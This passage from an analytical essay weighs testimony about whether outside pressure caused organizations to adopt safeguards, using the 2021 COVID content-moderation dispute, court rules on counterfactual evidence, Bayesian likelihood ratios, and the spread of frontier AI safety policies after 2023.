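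| Each side credits the other | There was contact, and neither side now wants to own the decision; again little about Y(0) | The company remembers the demands it met, and the officials remember the ones it refused |

Lobbying researchers usually find the third pattern, in which each side credits itself. But Dür also reported something like the fourth from research on European trade policy. Non-governmental organizations complained that business had the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the organizations' power. Both sides may have been sincere, since lobbyists notice their own defeats more than their opponents'.

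How much weight a pattern of answers deserves depends on the motives of each kind of respondent. An official who could have claimed credit for a safeguard, but says the company had already decided to adopt it, gives up that credit. Her statement deserves more weight than the same statement from an official whose ministry had no legal power to ask for the safeguard. The researcher should write down before the interviews which answer each respondent would prefer people to believe, because it is tempting to attribute a motive afterwards to anyone whose answer is inconvenient.

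### When agreement means little

Agreement between opponents is persuasive only if they would be unlikely to agree on something false. In *Ego versus Alter*, Delreux and Ohler tested how far two sides agree in a favourable setting. They surveyed 659 delegates to United Nations negotiations in 2018 and 2019 on chemicals, biodiversity and the environment in general, and asked how ambitious, active and influential the EU had been. They expected EU delegates to rate the EU more highly than other delegates did, but the two groups largely agreed. A slightly larger share of EU delegates thought it the most ambitious and most active participant, but there was no similar gap on influence.

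Delreux and Ohler took this as a sign that studies based on European sources are not biased. It is some evidence that those sources were not simply boasting. But the delegates had attended the same meetings, where the EU presented itself as a leader, and much of the published research describes it as one. If that reputation were exaggerated, both groups could have come to believe it. The delegates had also never seen a negotiation without the EU.

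The result also depends on whom researchers ask and about what. Delreux and Ohler summarized an earlier survey on climate negotiations in which a majority of European respondents, but only about a third of African respondents, recognized the EU as a leader.

People interviewed about an AI safeguard have even more opportunity to absorb one another's accounts. If a newspaper reported that the company gave in after a month of criticism, the campaigner, the official and much of the company's staff will have read it. If three of them repeat the report in interviews, their agreement is not further evidence that it is true.

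A shared career path has a similar effect. Suppose the ministry's adviser on AI used to work at the company, and the campaign's technical director used to share an office with the engineer. The three formally represent opposed interests, but they may have learned the story of the decision from the same conversation.

Opponents can also share a motive. A company and a ministry may both prefer to call a safeguard voluntary, and a company and a campaigner who want a law may both say that only pressure works.

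Shared mistakes can help detect a common source. Scholars who compare medieval manuscripts infer that two copies are related when both contain the same error, because two scribes are unlikely to make it separately. If three respondents repeat the wrong date that the newspaper gave for a meeting, they probably took it from the newspaper or from each other. Accurate agreement on an unpublished detail is more reassuring. If an engineer and an official separately remember that the ministry asked for ten days in its first draft, when the press only ever reported two weeks, both probably saw the draft.

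The interviewer can ask each respondent how she knows what she knows: "Were you in the room, did someone tell you, or did you read it?" The question is slightly rude but worth asking about every important fact. The researcher can then leave second-hand information out of the final comparison, which sometimes means that only one of six apparent witnesses still counts.

### Meta, Google and the White House

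The dispute over COVID-19 posts on social media shows how much accounts of the same decisions can vary. Platforms removed false or disputed claims about the virus and vaccines, and President Joe Biden's administration pressed them to do so.

On 16 July 2021 Biden said platforms such as Facebook were "killing people" by letting misinformation spread. The next day Guy Rosen, a vice president at Facebook (now Meta), replied that the company had removed more than 18 million pieces of COVID-19 misinformation and was not the reason the country had missed Biden's vaccination target. The White House press secretary, Jen Psaki, said the government was flagging posts to Facebook, but that companies decided for themselves what to remove. That September Google's YouTube extended its ban on false claims about COVID-19 vaccines to other vaccines. It presented the change as its own policy, developed in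 consultation with health experts.

In public, then, both sides treated the decisions as the companies' own and denied that pressure had determined them. Three years later, each side emphasized the other's role. In August 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote to Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, that senior officials had "repeatedly pressured" Meta's teams for months in 2021. He called the pressure wrong and said he regretted not having been more outspoken about it. The White House answered that it had encouraged responsible action while companies made independent choices.

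In January 2025, ten days before Donald Trump returned to office, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Biden's officials used to call Meta's staff and scream and curse at them. In September 2025, Google's lawyers wrote to Jordan's committee that officials had pressed the company to remove COVID-19 videos that did not break its rules. The lawyers called such pressure unacceptable.

The companies' incentives had also changed. In 2021 Democrats controlled the White House and Congress, and officials were talking about reviewing the law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. A company that admitted giving in would have looked weak and invited more demands. By August 2024 Jordan's committee had subpoenaed the companies' records, and Trump, who had repeatedly attacked Zuckerberg, stood a good chance of winning the election. When Google's lawyers wrote their letter, Trump's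 Justice Department was in court trying to break up part of Google's advertising business.

A company with reason to exaggerate the pressure in 2024, to please Republicans, had reason to hide it in 2021, so the change in incentives can't show which account was more accurate. The literal claims also changed less than the tone. Zuckerberg still wrote that "it was our decision whether or not to take content down", and he mentioned changes that Meta had made "in the wake of this pressure", which only hints that the pressure caused them. Google's lawyers maintained that the company had continued to develop and enforce its policies independently. Neither company stated what it would have removed if the officials had never contacted it.

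### What the Supreme Court wanted to see

Two states and five social media users had meanwhile sued federal officials, claiming that the government had caused platforms to suppress their posts. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided in June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that none of them had shown enough of a connection to seek a court order against the officials.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that the platforms had "independent incentives to moderate content and often exercised their own judgment". She accepted that officials had played a role in at least some decisions, but she objected that a lower court had grouped all the officials, platforms and topics together. A plaintiff had to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted the plaintiff's posts on it. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought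 that Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist and one of the users, had shown enough, given how persistently the White House had pressed Facebook.

Barrett's demand for specifics is good advice for interviewers too, but the ruling doesn't establish that the platforms would have done the same without pressure. The plaintiffs carried the burden of proof, and their failure to prove that Y(0) = 0 doesn't show that Y(0) = 1. They also wanted an order about the future, so they had to show that stopping the officials would help them. Barrett noted that platforms kept enforcing their COVID-19 rules after the government wound down its pandemic response. That is relevant to whether an order would change anything, but it is weak evidence about why the rules began, since a company may keep a rule after the pressure that produced it has gone.

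### Which documents help

Many of the emails that attracted attention in this dispute are poor evidence of causation. Angry messages from White House staff prove that there was pressure, but staff would have written the same messages whether the company then gave in, ignored them, or was about to act anyway.

Policies with known dates are more useful. Facebook announced in December 2020, before Biden took office, that it would remove debunked claims about COVID-19 vaccines. It would therefore almost certainly have removed some of these claims without pressure from Biden's officials, though perhaps not without pressure from health authorities, journalists and advertisers.

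The internal email that seems most damning is harder to interpret. In July 2021 Nick Clegg, then a senior Facebook executive, asked colleagues why the company had been removing claims that the Covid virus was man-made instead of labelling them or showing them to fewer people. A vice president answered that Facebook had been "under pressure from the administration and others to do more" and shouldn't have done it. The exchange was private and embarrassing to the company, and it predates any wish to please Jordan, whose committee published it in 2023.

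Yet Facebook had announced that ban on 8 February 2021, less than three weeks after Biden's inauguration. Barrett cited the same expansion of the rules as a step Facebook took before White House officials began communicating with it. The vice president may have wrongly attributed a winter decision to the disputes of the following spring and summer. Facebook may also have acted on what it expected from the new administration, or had contacts that aren't in the court record. Or the answer may have explained why the company kept the ban until May, not why it introduced it. Even a candid internal email may rely on an insider's faulty memory.

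A message sent to Facebook staff in early August 2021 is better evidence because it concerns work that was still under way. According to the message, the company's leaders wanted ideas for more aggressive measures against COVID-19 and vaccine misinformation because of the administration's continued criticism. Later that month, Facebook announced that it had removed more than three dozen pages, groups and accounts linked to 12 people whom campaigners had named as leading sources of vaccine misinformation. Biden's officials had publicly complained about the same 12 people. The campaigners' report had been out since March, so Facebook might have acted eventually, but given the August message, it probably would not have acted that month without the criticism.

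The record also contains refusals. In April 2021 Clegg told colleagues that a White House adviser, Andy Slavitt, was outraged that Facebook had not removed a joke suggesting that vaccinated people would one day be owed compensation. Clegg had resisted. Zuckerberg told Rogan about the same joke in 2025, so that part of his later account matches a record made before the incentives changed.

A researcher applying the EAR method would therefore rate these decisions separately. The administration probably had little influence on Facebook's decision to have rules against vaccine misinformation, and probably had a strong influence on the search for tougher measures in August 2021. Its influence failed in the case of the joke. The ban on claims that the virus was man-made remains unresolved without the drafts from January and early February 2021, which could show whether anyone proposed the ban before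 Biden took office and what reason they gave.

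## Deciding how much weight an answer deserves

A researcher who cannot get the missing drafts has to decide how much to believe the people who remember them. Courts face the same problem whenever a case depends on what someone would have done in other circumstances. New South Wales, England and the United States have quite different rules for this, and the reasons for the rules apply to safeguards better than the rules themselves do.

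### A patient's word

Suppose a surgeon fails to warn a patient about a possible injury, and the operation then causes it. To win damages, she usually has to prove that she would have refused the operation if she had known. She will almost certainly say so, and she may sincerely believe it.

In New South Wales, section 5D(3) of the *Civil Liability Act 2002* excludes anything an injured person says after the harm about what she would have done, unless it is against her interest. A court deciding what a particular patient would have done must rely on circumstances such as how badly she needed the operation or how she had responded to earlier warnings.

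The rule came from a 2002 review of Australian negligence law chaired by the judge David Ipp. Ipp's panel thought hindsight bias was so hard to counteract that such testimony had little value. It also worried that judges were deciding these cases on whether the patient seemed honest, whatever the circumstances suggested. Interviewers can likewise give too much weight to an engineer's answer because they like the engineer.

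In a 2011 case brought by Warragamba Winery, the judge applied the rule even to questions that a plaintiff's own lawyer asks after cross-examination, according to the law firm CBP's *Plaintiff's retrospective or self-serving statements not to be allowed into evidence*. On a lawyers' mailing list in 2008, Michael Jones objected that the rule seemed to trap patients, because a patient who says she would have accepted the operation loses her case, and if she says she would have refused it, her answer is not allowed as evidence. Bill Madden replied that the section was not as bad as it might first seem.

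When an executive says "we would have adopted it anyway", that is the kind of statement that New South Wales courts exclude. Judges must either admit or exclude such a statement, but a researcher can give it a small weight.

### When a public body says its mistake changed nothing

In England, the High Court must sometimes refuse a remedy to someone who proves that a council or minister acted unlawfully. Section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981, added by the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015*, requires this if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the claimant would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct. The only exception is for reasons of exceptional public interest. Previously, judges could refuse a remedy on this ground only if the outcome would inevitably have been the same. The rule spares public bodies from retaking decisions because of errors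 that did not affect the outcome.

It also gives them an obvious temptation. Legal Action Group's *R (Mark Logan) v Havering LBC* quotes the judgment in a 2015 case about council tax in the London borough of Havering. The judge, Nicholas Blake, said that courts should normally rely on material from the time of the decision and not on "post-decision speculation by an individual decision maker". Otherwise an authority that had broken the law could defeat a challenge just by declaring that obeying it would have made no difference.

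In *United Trade Action Group Ltd v TfL* (2021), the Court of Appeal gave another reason for caution about evidence that officials produce later: an explanation written after a decision cannot have played any part in making it. Courts generally won't admit a later account that contradicts the record, but they may admit one that clarifies it. These remarks did not affect the result, and the judges would have been inclined to admit the disputed evidence. UK Human Rights Blog's *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (2013) describes the arrangement as a sort of deal. Claimants can rarely question officials in person, so the authority's version of the facts usually wins, and in return the courts hold the authority to its formal records. Researchers are in a similar position to claimants because they can't cross-examine executives.

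Judges still want to hear from the decision maker, though. *Greenfields (IOW) Limited v Isle of Wight Council* (2025) concerned permission to build 473 homes. The council had failed to publish an agreement under which the developer would pay £406,359 towards improving two road junctions. Its lawyer argued that publication would have changed nothing. But the documents gave at least three estimates of the cost of the work, from about £777,000 to £1.36 million, and no witness explained how the council had arrived at £406,359. The council lost, and one of the judges, Rabinder Singh, added that the court should get a full and clear explanation in a witness statement, without having to piece one together from scattered documents.

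The Home Secretary made a similar mistake with a woman from St Lucia who applied to settle in Britain under the Windrush scheme. The Home Secretary refused the application because the woman had not lived in the country continuously, and never considered an exception. A judge decided that the Home Secretary would have refused an exception anyway. The Court of Appeal overturned that decision in 2025 because there was no evidence of what the Home Secretary would have done, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Substantially Different* (2026) explains. Jackson writes in *The “highly likely” test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act* that no appeal court had previously reversed a refusal of relief under section 31(2A).

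Public bodies sometimes win, and *Making a difference* (Green and Rowlands, 2026) describes several cases that show what persuades judges. A Welsh national park authority approved two farm developments without the required environmental assessments. Experts later completed the assessments and recommended materially the same conditions that the authority had already imposed. The London borough of Bromley closed an adult education centre without consulting its users, but it fully explained to the court the budget and housing pressures behind the closure. The judge concluded that nothing the users could have said would have changed the outcome.

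The national park case is the more useful model for a study of safeguards because something close to the hypothetical case had actually happened. An AI company might have similar evidence if it had also given outsiders the same access to a minor product that no official or campaigner was watching.

Many decisions at AI companies are recorded in less detail than a planning committee's. The London Metal Exchange cancelled a day's nickel trades after hurried online meetings on the morning of 8 March 2022, at which nobody took formal notes. Bishop's *Some recent cases on witness statements* recounts that when traders sued, the court accepted the participants' recollections, which emails from the time sometimes supported. But it found their statements "less helpful" where the participants seemed to be reconstructing what they must have been thinking. An insider's account of what a company would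 have decided without outside pressure is nearly always a reconstruction of that kind.

### An employer who says it would have acted anyway

In the leading American case, an Ohio school board decided in 1971 not to renew the contract of a teacher named Doyle. He had called a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress, and the courts treated the call as protected speech. He had also made an obscene gesture at two pupils, and the board's letter gave both incidents as reasons. A lower court ordered the board to reinstate him because the radio call had played a substantial part in its decision.

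In *Mt. Healthy City Board of Ed. v. Doyle* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that an employee must first show that protected speech was a motivating factor in the employer's decision. The employer must then show that it more likely than not would have made the same decision without that speech. Middle Tennessee State University's *Mount Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* calls this the "same-decision defense". The justices allowed the defence because an employee should be neither worse off nor better off for speaking. Without this defence, a teacher about to be dismissed for good reasons could keep the job through protected speech, such as a call to a radio station.

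In the 1983 labour case *NLRB v. Transportation Management*, the US Supreme Court explained why an employer who acted partly from an illegal motive should have to prove that it would have made the same decision anyway. The employer created the confusion about its motives, so it should bear the risk that nobody can sort them out. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), the justices also distinguished a decision that would have been justified from one that the employer would have made. Executives explaining a safeguard often confuse the two. A manager who says that outside testing was good for business has shown only that the company had a reason to adopt it.

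A company that adopts a safeguard under pressure has usually done nothing wrong. This weakens the 1983 argument for placing the burden on the company, although it is still the side that has the records.

A burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear, so a verdict is a poor substitute for an estimate. The plaintiffs' failure in *Murthy v. Missouri*, for example, left open what the platforms would have done without government pressure. Suppose the evidence gives a 65 percent chance that an organization would have acted anyway. An American employer using the *Mt. Healthy* defence would win. An English council would probably lose, because its standard is "highly likely". An AI company defending a dismissal under California's SB 53 would also lose, because it needs clear and convincing proof. A researcher doesn't have to pick a winner and can report the 65 percent estimate.

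### From an answer to a probability

In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017), the political scientist Tasha Fairfield and the physicist Andrew Charman explained how to turn evidence about a single case into a probability. They used Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The *prior* odds are the odds before the researcher considers a piece of evidence, and the *posterior* odds are the odds afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable the evidence is if the claim is false.

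In the invented case of outside testing, let H be the claim that the company would have adopted the testing within a year without the pressure. The researcher starts by giving H a 50 percent chance of being true. Before she interviews a manager who would prefer people to believe H, she writes down how likely the manager is to give each answer.

| Manager's answer | Probability if H is true | Probability if H is false | Likelihood ratio | Chance of H afterwards |
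|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We would have done it anyway" | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 60% |
| "We would not have done it" | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 17% |
| No clear answer | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 25% |

If the manager says "anyway", the odds that the company would have adopted the safeguard without outside pressure rise from 1 to 1.5, a probability of 60 percent. The increase is small because the manager would probably have said this even if it were false. If the manager admits that the company would not have acted, the probability falls to 17 percent.

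In the last row, the manager's failure to say "anyway" counts against H because a manager who could truthfully have said it would nearly always have done so. This inference fails if lawyers have told her not to discuss the subject, because she would then be equally likely to stay silent whether or not H is true, and the ratio would be 1.

The average of the table's three final percentages, weighted by the probability of each answer, must also equal the percentage the researcher started with. She expects to hear "anyway" with probability 0.75, an admission with probability 0.15, and no clear answer with probability 0.10, which gives a weighted average of 50, her starting point. She therefore cannot choose ratios under which every possible answer would support the same conclusion. An answer she expects can change her estimate only a little, and the answers she does not expect have to change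 it more.

Suppose an advocate says that the company acted only because of her campaign. If she would say this with probability 0.6 when H is true and 0.9 when it is false, the ratio is 0.67, and the chance of H falls from 60 back to 50 percent. The two accounts cancel only because their ratios are reciprocals. An advocate who knew nothing of the company's plans might say the same with probability 0.85 if H were true and 0.9 if it were false. Her ratio would be 0.94, and the chance of H would fall only to 59 percent.

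The probabilities for a false H need particular care, because H can be false in several ways. Suppose the manager would say "anyway" with probability 0.8 if the company would have adopted testing after 18 months, and 0.4 if it never would have. If the two cases are equally likely, the average is the 0.6 in the table. If "never" is three times as likely as "after 18 months", the average falls to 0.5 and the ratio for "anyway" rises to 1.8.

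### Statements against interest

The manager's admission is a *statement against interest*, one that would hurt the speaker if believed. New South Wales admits such statements as evidence, and American courts have a similar exception to their ban on hearsay (second-hand evidence). The reasoning is that people seldom tell lies that hurt themselves. It also applies to an advocate who concedes that the company had already decided before her campaign began. If she would concede this with probability 0.25 when H is true and 0.05 when it is false, her statement raises the probability of H from 50 to 83 percent.

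How much weight an answer deserves depends on the speaker's interest when she spoke and on whom she was speaking to. Suppose the manager's company wants a law that would bind its rivals, so it helps her to say "we would not have done it without pressure." She might then say it with probability 0.4 if H were true and 0.6 if it were false, which lowers the chance of H only to 40 percent, compared with 17 percent when the same statement went against her interest.

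A statement against the speaker's interest can still be an honest mistake. The Facebook vice president who privately blamed the administration for a ban may have mixed up the dates, even though the admission was embarrassing. Managers may sometimes wrongly credit outside pressure because a public row is easier to remember than a budget meeting. If so, the probability of an admission when H is true might be 0.15 instead of 0.05, which would make the ratio 0.6 and the chance of H 38 percent.

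### Five colleagues and one story

If five colleagues each say that the company would have acted anyway, multiplying their ratios is correct only if their answers are independent given whether H is true. In that case, the combined ratio is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which raises the chance of H from 50 to 88 percent. If all five are repeating one story they heard at the same staff meeting, they supply one piece of evidence, and the chance rises only to 60 percent.

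In general, the ratio for a second witness should take the first one's answer into account:

combined ratio = ratio for the first answer × (probability of the second answer given the first, if H is true ÷ the same probability if H is false).

When the second witness is certain to repeat the first, both probabilities in the brackets are 1 and her answer adds nothing. Similarly, if an engineer has just reread the project plan and the researcher already has a copy, she shouldn't count the engineer's description of it as additional evidence.

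Usually she won't know whether colleagues are repeating a story. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that they are. The probability that all five say "anyway" is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9⁵ if H is true, and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6⁵ if it is false. The ratio of the two is 2.2, which makes the chance of H 69 percent. Even a one-in-five chance of a shared story would reduce the chance of H from 88 percent to 78 percent.

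More agreement can weaken the case for H. If twenty colleagues all say "anyway", and the researcher again started with an even chance that they share a story, the chance of H is 63 percent, lower than when five say it. Even if H were true, a couple of twenty independent witnesses would probably answer differently, so perfect agreement suggests that somebody has told them what to say or that they have convinced themselves of it. The engineer Lachlan Gunn and colleagues found a similar effect in 2016 when they modelled witnesses picking a suspect from a police line-up.

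How much one dissenter matters also depends on whether the other answers are independent. Suppose nine managers say the company would have adopted the safeguard anyway, and a tenth, against her interest, says it would not have. A researcher who treats all ten answers as independent gets an 88 percent probability that the company would have acted anyway. If the nine share one story, the probability is 23 percent. The New South Wales rule, which would ignore the nine altogether, gives 17 percent. In this example, the strict legal rule is a better approximation than treating every answer as independent, if the managers have been talking to one another.

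### Changing the inputs

These numbers are imprecise, so the researcher should change them and see which conclusions still hold. The table keeps the likelihood ratios used so far and varies the starting point.

| Evidence | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager says "anyway" | 27% | 60% | 86% |
| Manager says "anyway", advocate says the opposite (ratio 0.67) | 20% | 50% | 80% |
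| Manager admits the company would not have acted | 5% | 17% | 44% |
| Five independent colleagues say "anyway" | 65% | 88% | 97% |
| Five colleagues repeat one story | 27% | 60% | 86% |

After a single "anyway", the result still depends mostly on the starting point, even if the ratio changes. The middle figure is 53 percent if the manager would have said "anyway" with probability 0.8 when it was false, and 67 percent if that probability were 0.45. Such statements alone therefore don't support strong conclusions.

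The result from the admission is more robust. It leaves H less likely than not for any starting point below 83 percent, or below 67 percent if the ratio were 0.5 instead of 0.2. The result for five independent colleagues also holds for a low starting point, but it fails if they were not independent, and independence is the assumption a researcher is least able to check.

Because the starting estimate strongly affects the result, the researcher should base it on something other than the interviews. If three of the company's last ten comparable projects went ahead without outside demand, she might start at 30 percent, and the manager's claim that the safeguard would have been adopted anyway would raise that to 39. She should write down the starting estimate before hearing anyone's account. Otherwise the account will influence the estimate, and she will count the same evidence twice.

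### Where the ratios come from

The studies that could check such answers against the truth found them weakly informative at best. That is a good reason to keep ratios for opinions close to 1, though the studies don't provide a figure for AI executives.

Fairfield and Charman advised imagining, in turn, a world in which each hypothesis is true, and asking how surprising the evidence would be there. They also suggested expressing ratios in decibels, as engineers do for sound, so that analysts could judge evidence as louder or quieter and add the numbers instead of multiplying them. On that scale, the manager's "anyway" is about 2 decibels and the admission about minus 7. A researcher could ask several colleagues to estimate the ratios separately, without knowing what the respondents said, and use the spread of their estimates as a range.

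Counting past cases would be better. Suppose researchers found 20 decisions in which companies later proved willing to act without pressure, perhaps by going ahead after an expected law collapsed early, and 20 in which they proved unwilling. If managers had said "anyway" in 18 of the first group and 12 of the second, the estimated ratio would be 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 1.0 to 2.2, so one manager's "anyway" could leave the chance of H anywhere from 50 to 69 percent. Nobody has assembled even this many cases for AI safeguards.

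Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations*, proposed a more ambitious kind of calibration. They accepted that hypothetical answers are biased, but noticed that they usually correlate strongly with real choices. So they used cases where the real choice was known to learn how answers relate to behaviour, and then applied that relationship to the situation nobody had observed. In the simplest version,

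real outcome = β × hypothetical answer,

and the estimated effect is β times the difference between the answers for the two situations. For example, suppose that across many past proposals, a 10-point rise in the predicted chance of adoption went with a 6-point rise in actual adoption, so that β is 0.6. If respondents then give a safeguard an 80 percent chance with pressure and 40 percent without it, the calibrated effect of the pressure is 24 points instead of 40.

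Bernheim and colleagues tested the method on snack purchases at 25 and 75 cents, and on an online lending platform where sponsors matched some of the loans. In both tests, an experiment measured the true effect, and the calibrated estimates came close to it. Some simpler remedies did worse in the snack experiment. Asking people to take their choices seriously, or to guess what others would choose, mostly introduced new biases without removing the old one.

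The method requires the relationship between answers and behaviour to stay the same in both situations. Bernheim and colleagues said it was no panacea, and expected it to work best when researchers can describe a situation fully and respondents can easily picture the decision. When they used only snack purchases at the high price, they could still estimate the effect of the lower price very accurately. When they used only purchases at the low price, the estimate was less accurate, because reactions to cheap snacks did not cover the range of reactions to expensive ones. If researchers can observe AI companies only under pressure, they may have the same trouble estimating what companies would do without it.

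The method also works better with people who resemble the decision makers than with the decision makers themselves. Safety staff at other companies could read old proposals with the company names removed and rate how likely each was to go ahead. Researchers could compare the ratings with what happened, as long as the staff did not recognise the proposals, but in a field this small they often would.

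Until someone does this work, critics can fairly object that the ratios are invented. Fairfield and Charman acknowledged that analysts will often disagree about such numbers and that assigning them to every piece of evidence is impractical. In 2021 the political scientist Sherry Zaks went further and questioned whether Bayesian process tracing delivers the advantages its supporters promise. An estimate of 60 percent can mislead readers because it looks like a measurement, and someone who quotes it may leave out the guesses behind it.

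But a researcher who writes that she found the manager "fairly convincing" has made a similar guess, and readers can't tell whether she meant a ratio of 1.5 or 15, which would raise even odds to 94 percent. If she states 1.5, a critic can replace it with 1.1 and recalculate. Doing the arithmetic also makes it easier to notice errors that prose can hide, such as counting one story five times. The method is therefore useful for comparing assumptions, but its output is not a measurement.

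### What to report

A study that gives a probability should also give the prior, the likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, the range of results under other reasonable inputs, and the document that would change the result most.

Suppose the researcher in the invented case starts at 50 percent and gives the manager's "anyway" a ratio of 1.5. She also knows that finance rejected the testing budget in February, before the pressure began. She thinks this would have happened with probability 0.2 if H were true and 0.5 if it were false, a ratio of 0.4. The odds are then 1.5 × 0.4, or 0.6, and the chance of H is 38 percent. For the range, she lets the prior vary from 30 to 60 percent, the manager's ratio from 1.1 to 2, and the ratio for the budget from 0.3 to 0.6. Her report might read:

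> We estimate a 38 percent chance that the company would have adopted outside testing within a year without the pressure. We started from 50 percent, then gave the manager's statement a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and the rejected budget a ratio of 0.4. We gave the campaigner's claim a ratio of 1 because she would have made it either way. Other reasonable inputs give results from 12 to 64 percent. The minutes of the February finance meeting would change the result most. Our estimate would rise to about 71 percent if finance only postponed the budget, and fall to about 13 percent if it cancelled the project.

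The last two figures assume that finance would have postponed the budget, instead of cancelling the project, with probability 0.8 if H were true and 0.2 if H were false. Naming the minutes gives the company a chance to prove its case.

If the company declines to release the minutes, its refusal is also evidence. Suppose it would release them with probability 0.7 if they showed a postponement and 0.1 if they showed a cancellation. Its refusal then lowers the chance of H from 38 to 24 percent. A company that never releases minutes would have refused in either case, so the estimate should stay at 38 percent.

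## The procedure applied to frontier safety policies

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy on 19 September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted eleven more by March 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The spread of these policies is a good test case for the whole procedure because governments, companies and METR have all described their part in it, and most of the relevant documents are dated. No researcher seems to have asked the people involved what would have happened without outside pressure, so for now the procedure has to rely on their public statements, which support only estimates with wide ranges.

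### Which pressure, which policy, by when

Any published document counts here as a frontier safety policy if it states which dangerous capabilities the company will test for and how it will respond. A stricter definition would shorten the list. METR found capability thresholds (levels of ability that trigger new precautions) in nine of the twelve policies, conditions for halting a model's release in eight, and conditions for halting its development in seven.

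In October 2023 Amazon, Meta and Microsoft sent the British government descriptions of their safety practices. A looser definition would count those replies as policies, and Meta's would then date from sixteen months before it published its own framework. The estimates here exclude them because a company can answer a minister's questions without adopting a standing policy.

METR is hard to classify. It proposed these policies and encouraged companies to adopt them, as a campaigner might, but it also helped Anthropic design its tests. A study should therefore ask about a world with METR's proposal and a world without it. The main question might be:

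> Suppose that from January 2023 no government had asked any AI company for a safety policy or commitment, and no campaigner, journalist, customer or investor had called for one. Suppose also that METR still made its proposal and companies still expected some regulation eventually. What is the chance that Anthropic would have published a frontier safety policy by 19 September 2024? For each of the other eleven companies, what is the chance that it would have published one by 31 March 2025?

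### The documents in order

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make voluntary safety commitments to the White House |
| September 2023 | Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asks leading companies to set out their safety policies |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 26 September 2023 | METR, then called ARC Evals, publishes its proposal for such policies |
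| 26 October 2023 | OpenAI describes its plans for a policy in an update for Britain's AI Safety Summit |
| 27 October 2023 | The British government publishes the companies' replies |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies at the AI summit in Seoul promise to publish policies |
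| January 2025 | The new Trump administration revokes its predecessor's AI safety requirements |
| February 2025 | The Seoul deadline arrives with the Paris summit; Meta, Amazon, Cohere and others publish policies |
| July 2025 | The European Union publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, which takes effect in January 2026 |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause if its safeguards fall behind |

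METR's proposal appeared a week after Anthropic's policy, but METR had the idea first. In its launch announcement, Anthropic credited METR with originating the framework that "inspired our approach".

In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR wrote that it had been consulting several parties about the idea, and a footnote cited statements by Anthropic, Donelan and a California state senator. Donelan and Anthropic may therefore have got the idea from the same source. If so, her request and Anthropic's policy could be similar and appear in the same month without either having caused the other.

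Her request alone almost certainly did not produce Anthropic's policy. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, dated 27 October, says she made the request "last month", so it came at most 18 days before the policy. That is very little time for a company to invent a policy that restricts its main product. The wider political climate is harder to rule out, because Anthropic wrote in the policy's first version that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of METR's framework and of "emerging government policy".

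Summits seem to have affected the timing of the next two policies. OpenAI announced its plans six days before the British summit opened, and Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit. A company with a policy nearly ready will tend to release it when ministers are paying attention, so these dates are better evidence that the summits brought the announcements forward than that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would otherwise have had no policy.

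None of the remaining nine had published a policy when the Seoul summit met, although Anthropic's had been public for eight months. Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Magic, an American start-up, published theirs that summer, and most of the others did so around the February 2025 deadline.

### What each side has said

Anthropic has described its motives differently to different audiences. When it announced its Responsible Scaling Policy, it credited METR. A month later, in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the British government, Anthropic wrote that it was "heartened" by the government's support for the idea, agreed with it, and wanted every frontier developer to adopt such a policy. The next sentence begins "This motivated the publication of our Responsible Scaling Policy". "This" could refer to the government's support or to Anthropic's own wish to see rivals follow.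 A few lines later, the company described the measures as ones "we are unilaterally adopting". An interviewer could have asked what "this" meant, but the text doesn't settle it, and the ambiguity suited a company writing to the host of a summit it was about to attend.

Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller account when it announced the third version of the policy. It had hoped in 2023 that the policy would make its staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, encourage rivals to introduce similar policies, and build agreement about the risks. It had also hoped to coordinate with governments by the time the most demanding safeguards became necessary. None of these motives is a response to a demand, though the last shows the company was planning around what governments might do.

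In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months", and took this as a sign that its policy had encouraged them. Google DeepMind took eight months. Anthropic's inference relies on the kind of before-and-after comparison that misled the job trainees, since the British request, two summits and METR's proposal all fell in the same period and could also have prompted the frameworks.

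The British government's press release said the companies had published their policies "following a request from the Technology Secretary", which is true of their replies to that request. But the release also described responsible capability scaling, the government's name for the central idea, as "something several are already putting into action". Capability scaling was only one of nine subjects the request covered, according to the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The others included security, watermarking and the reporting of vulnerabilities.

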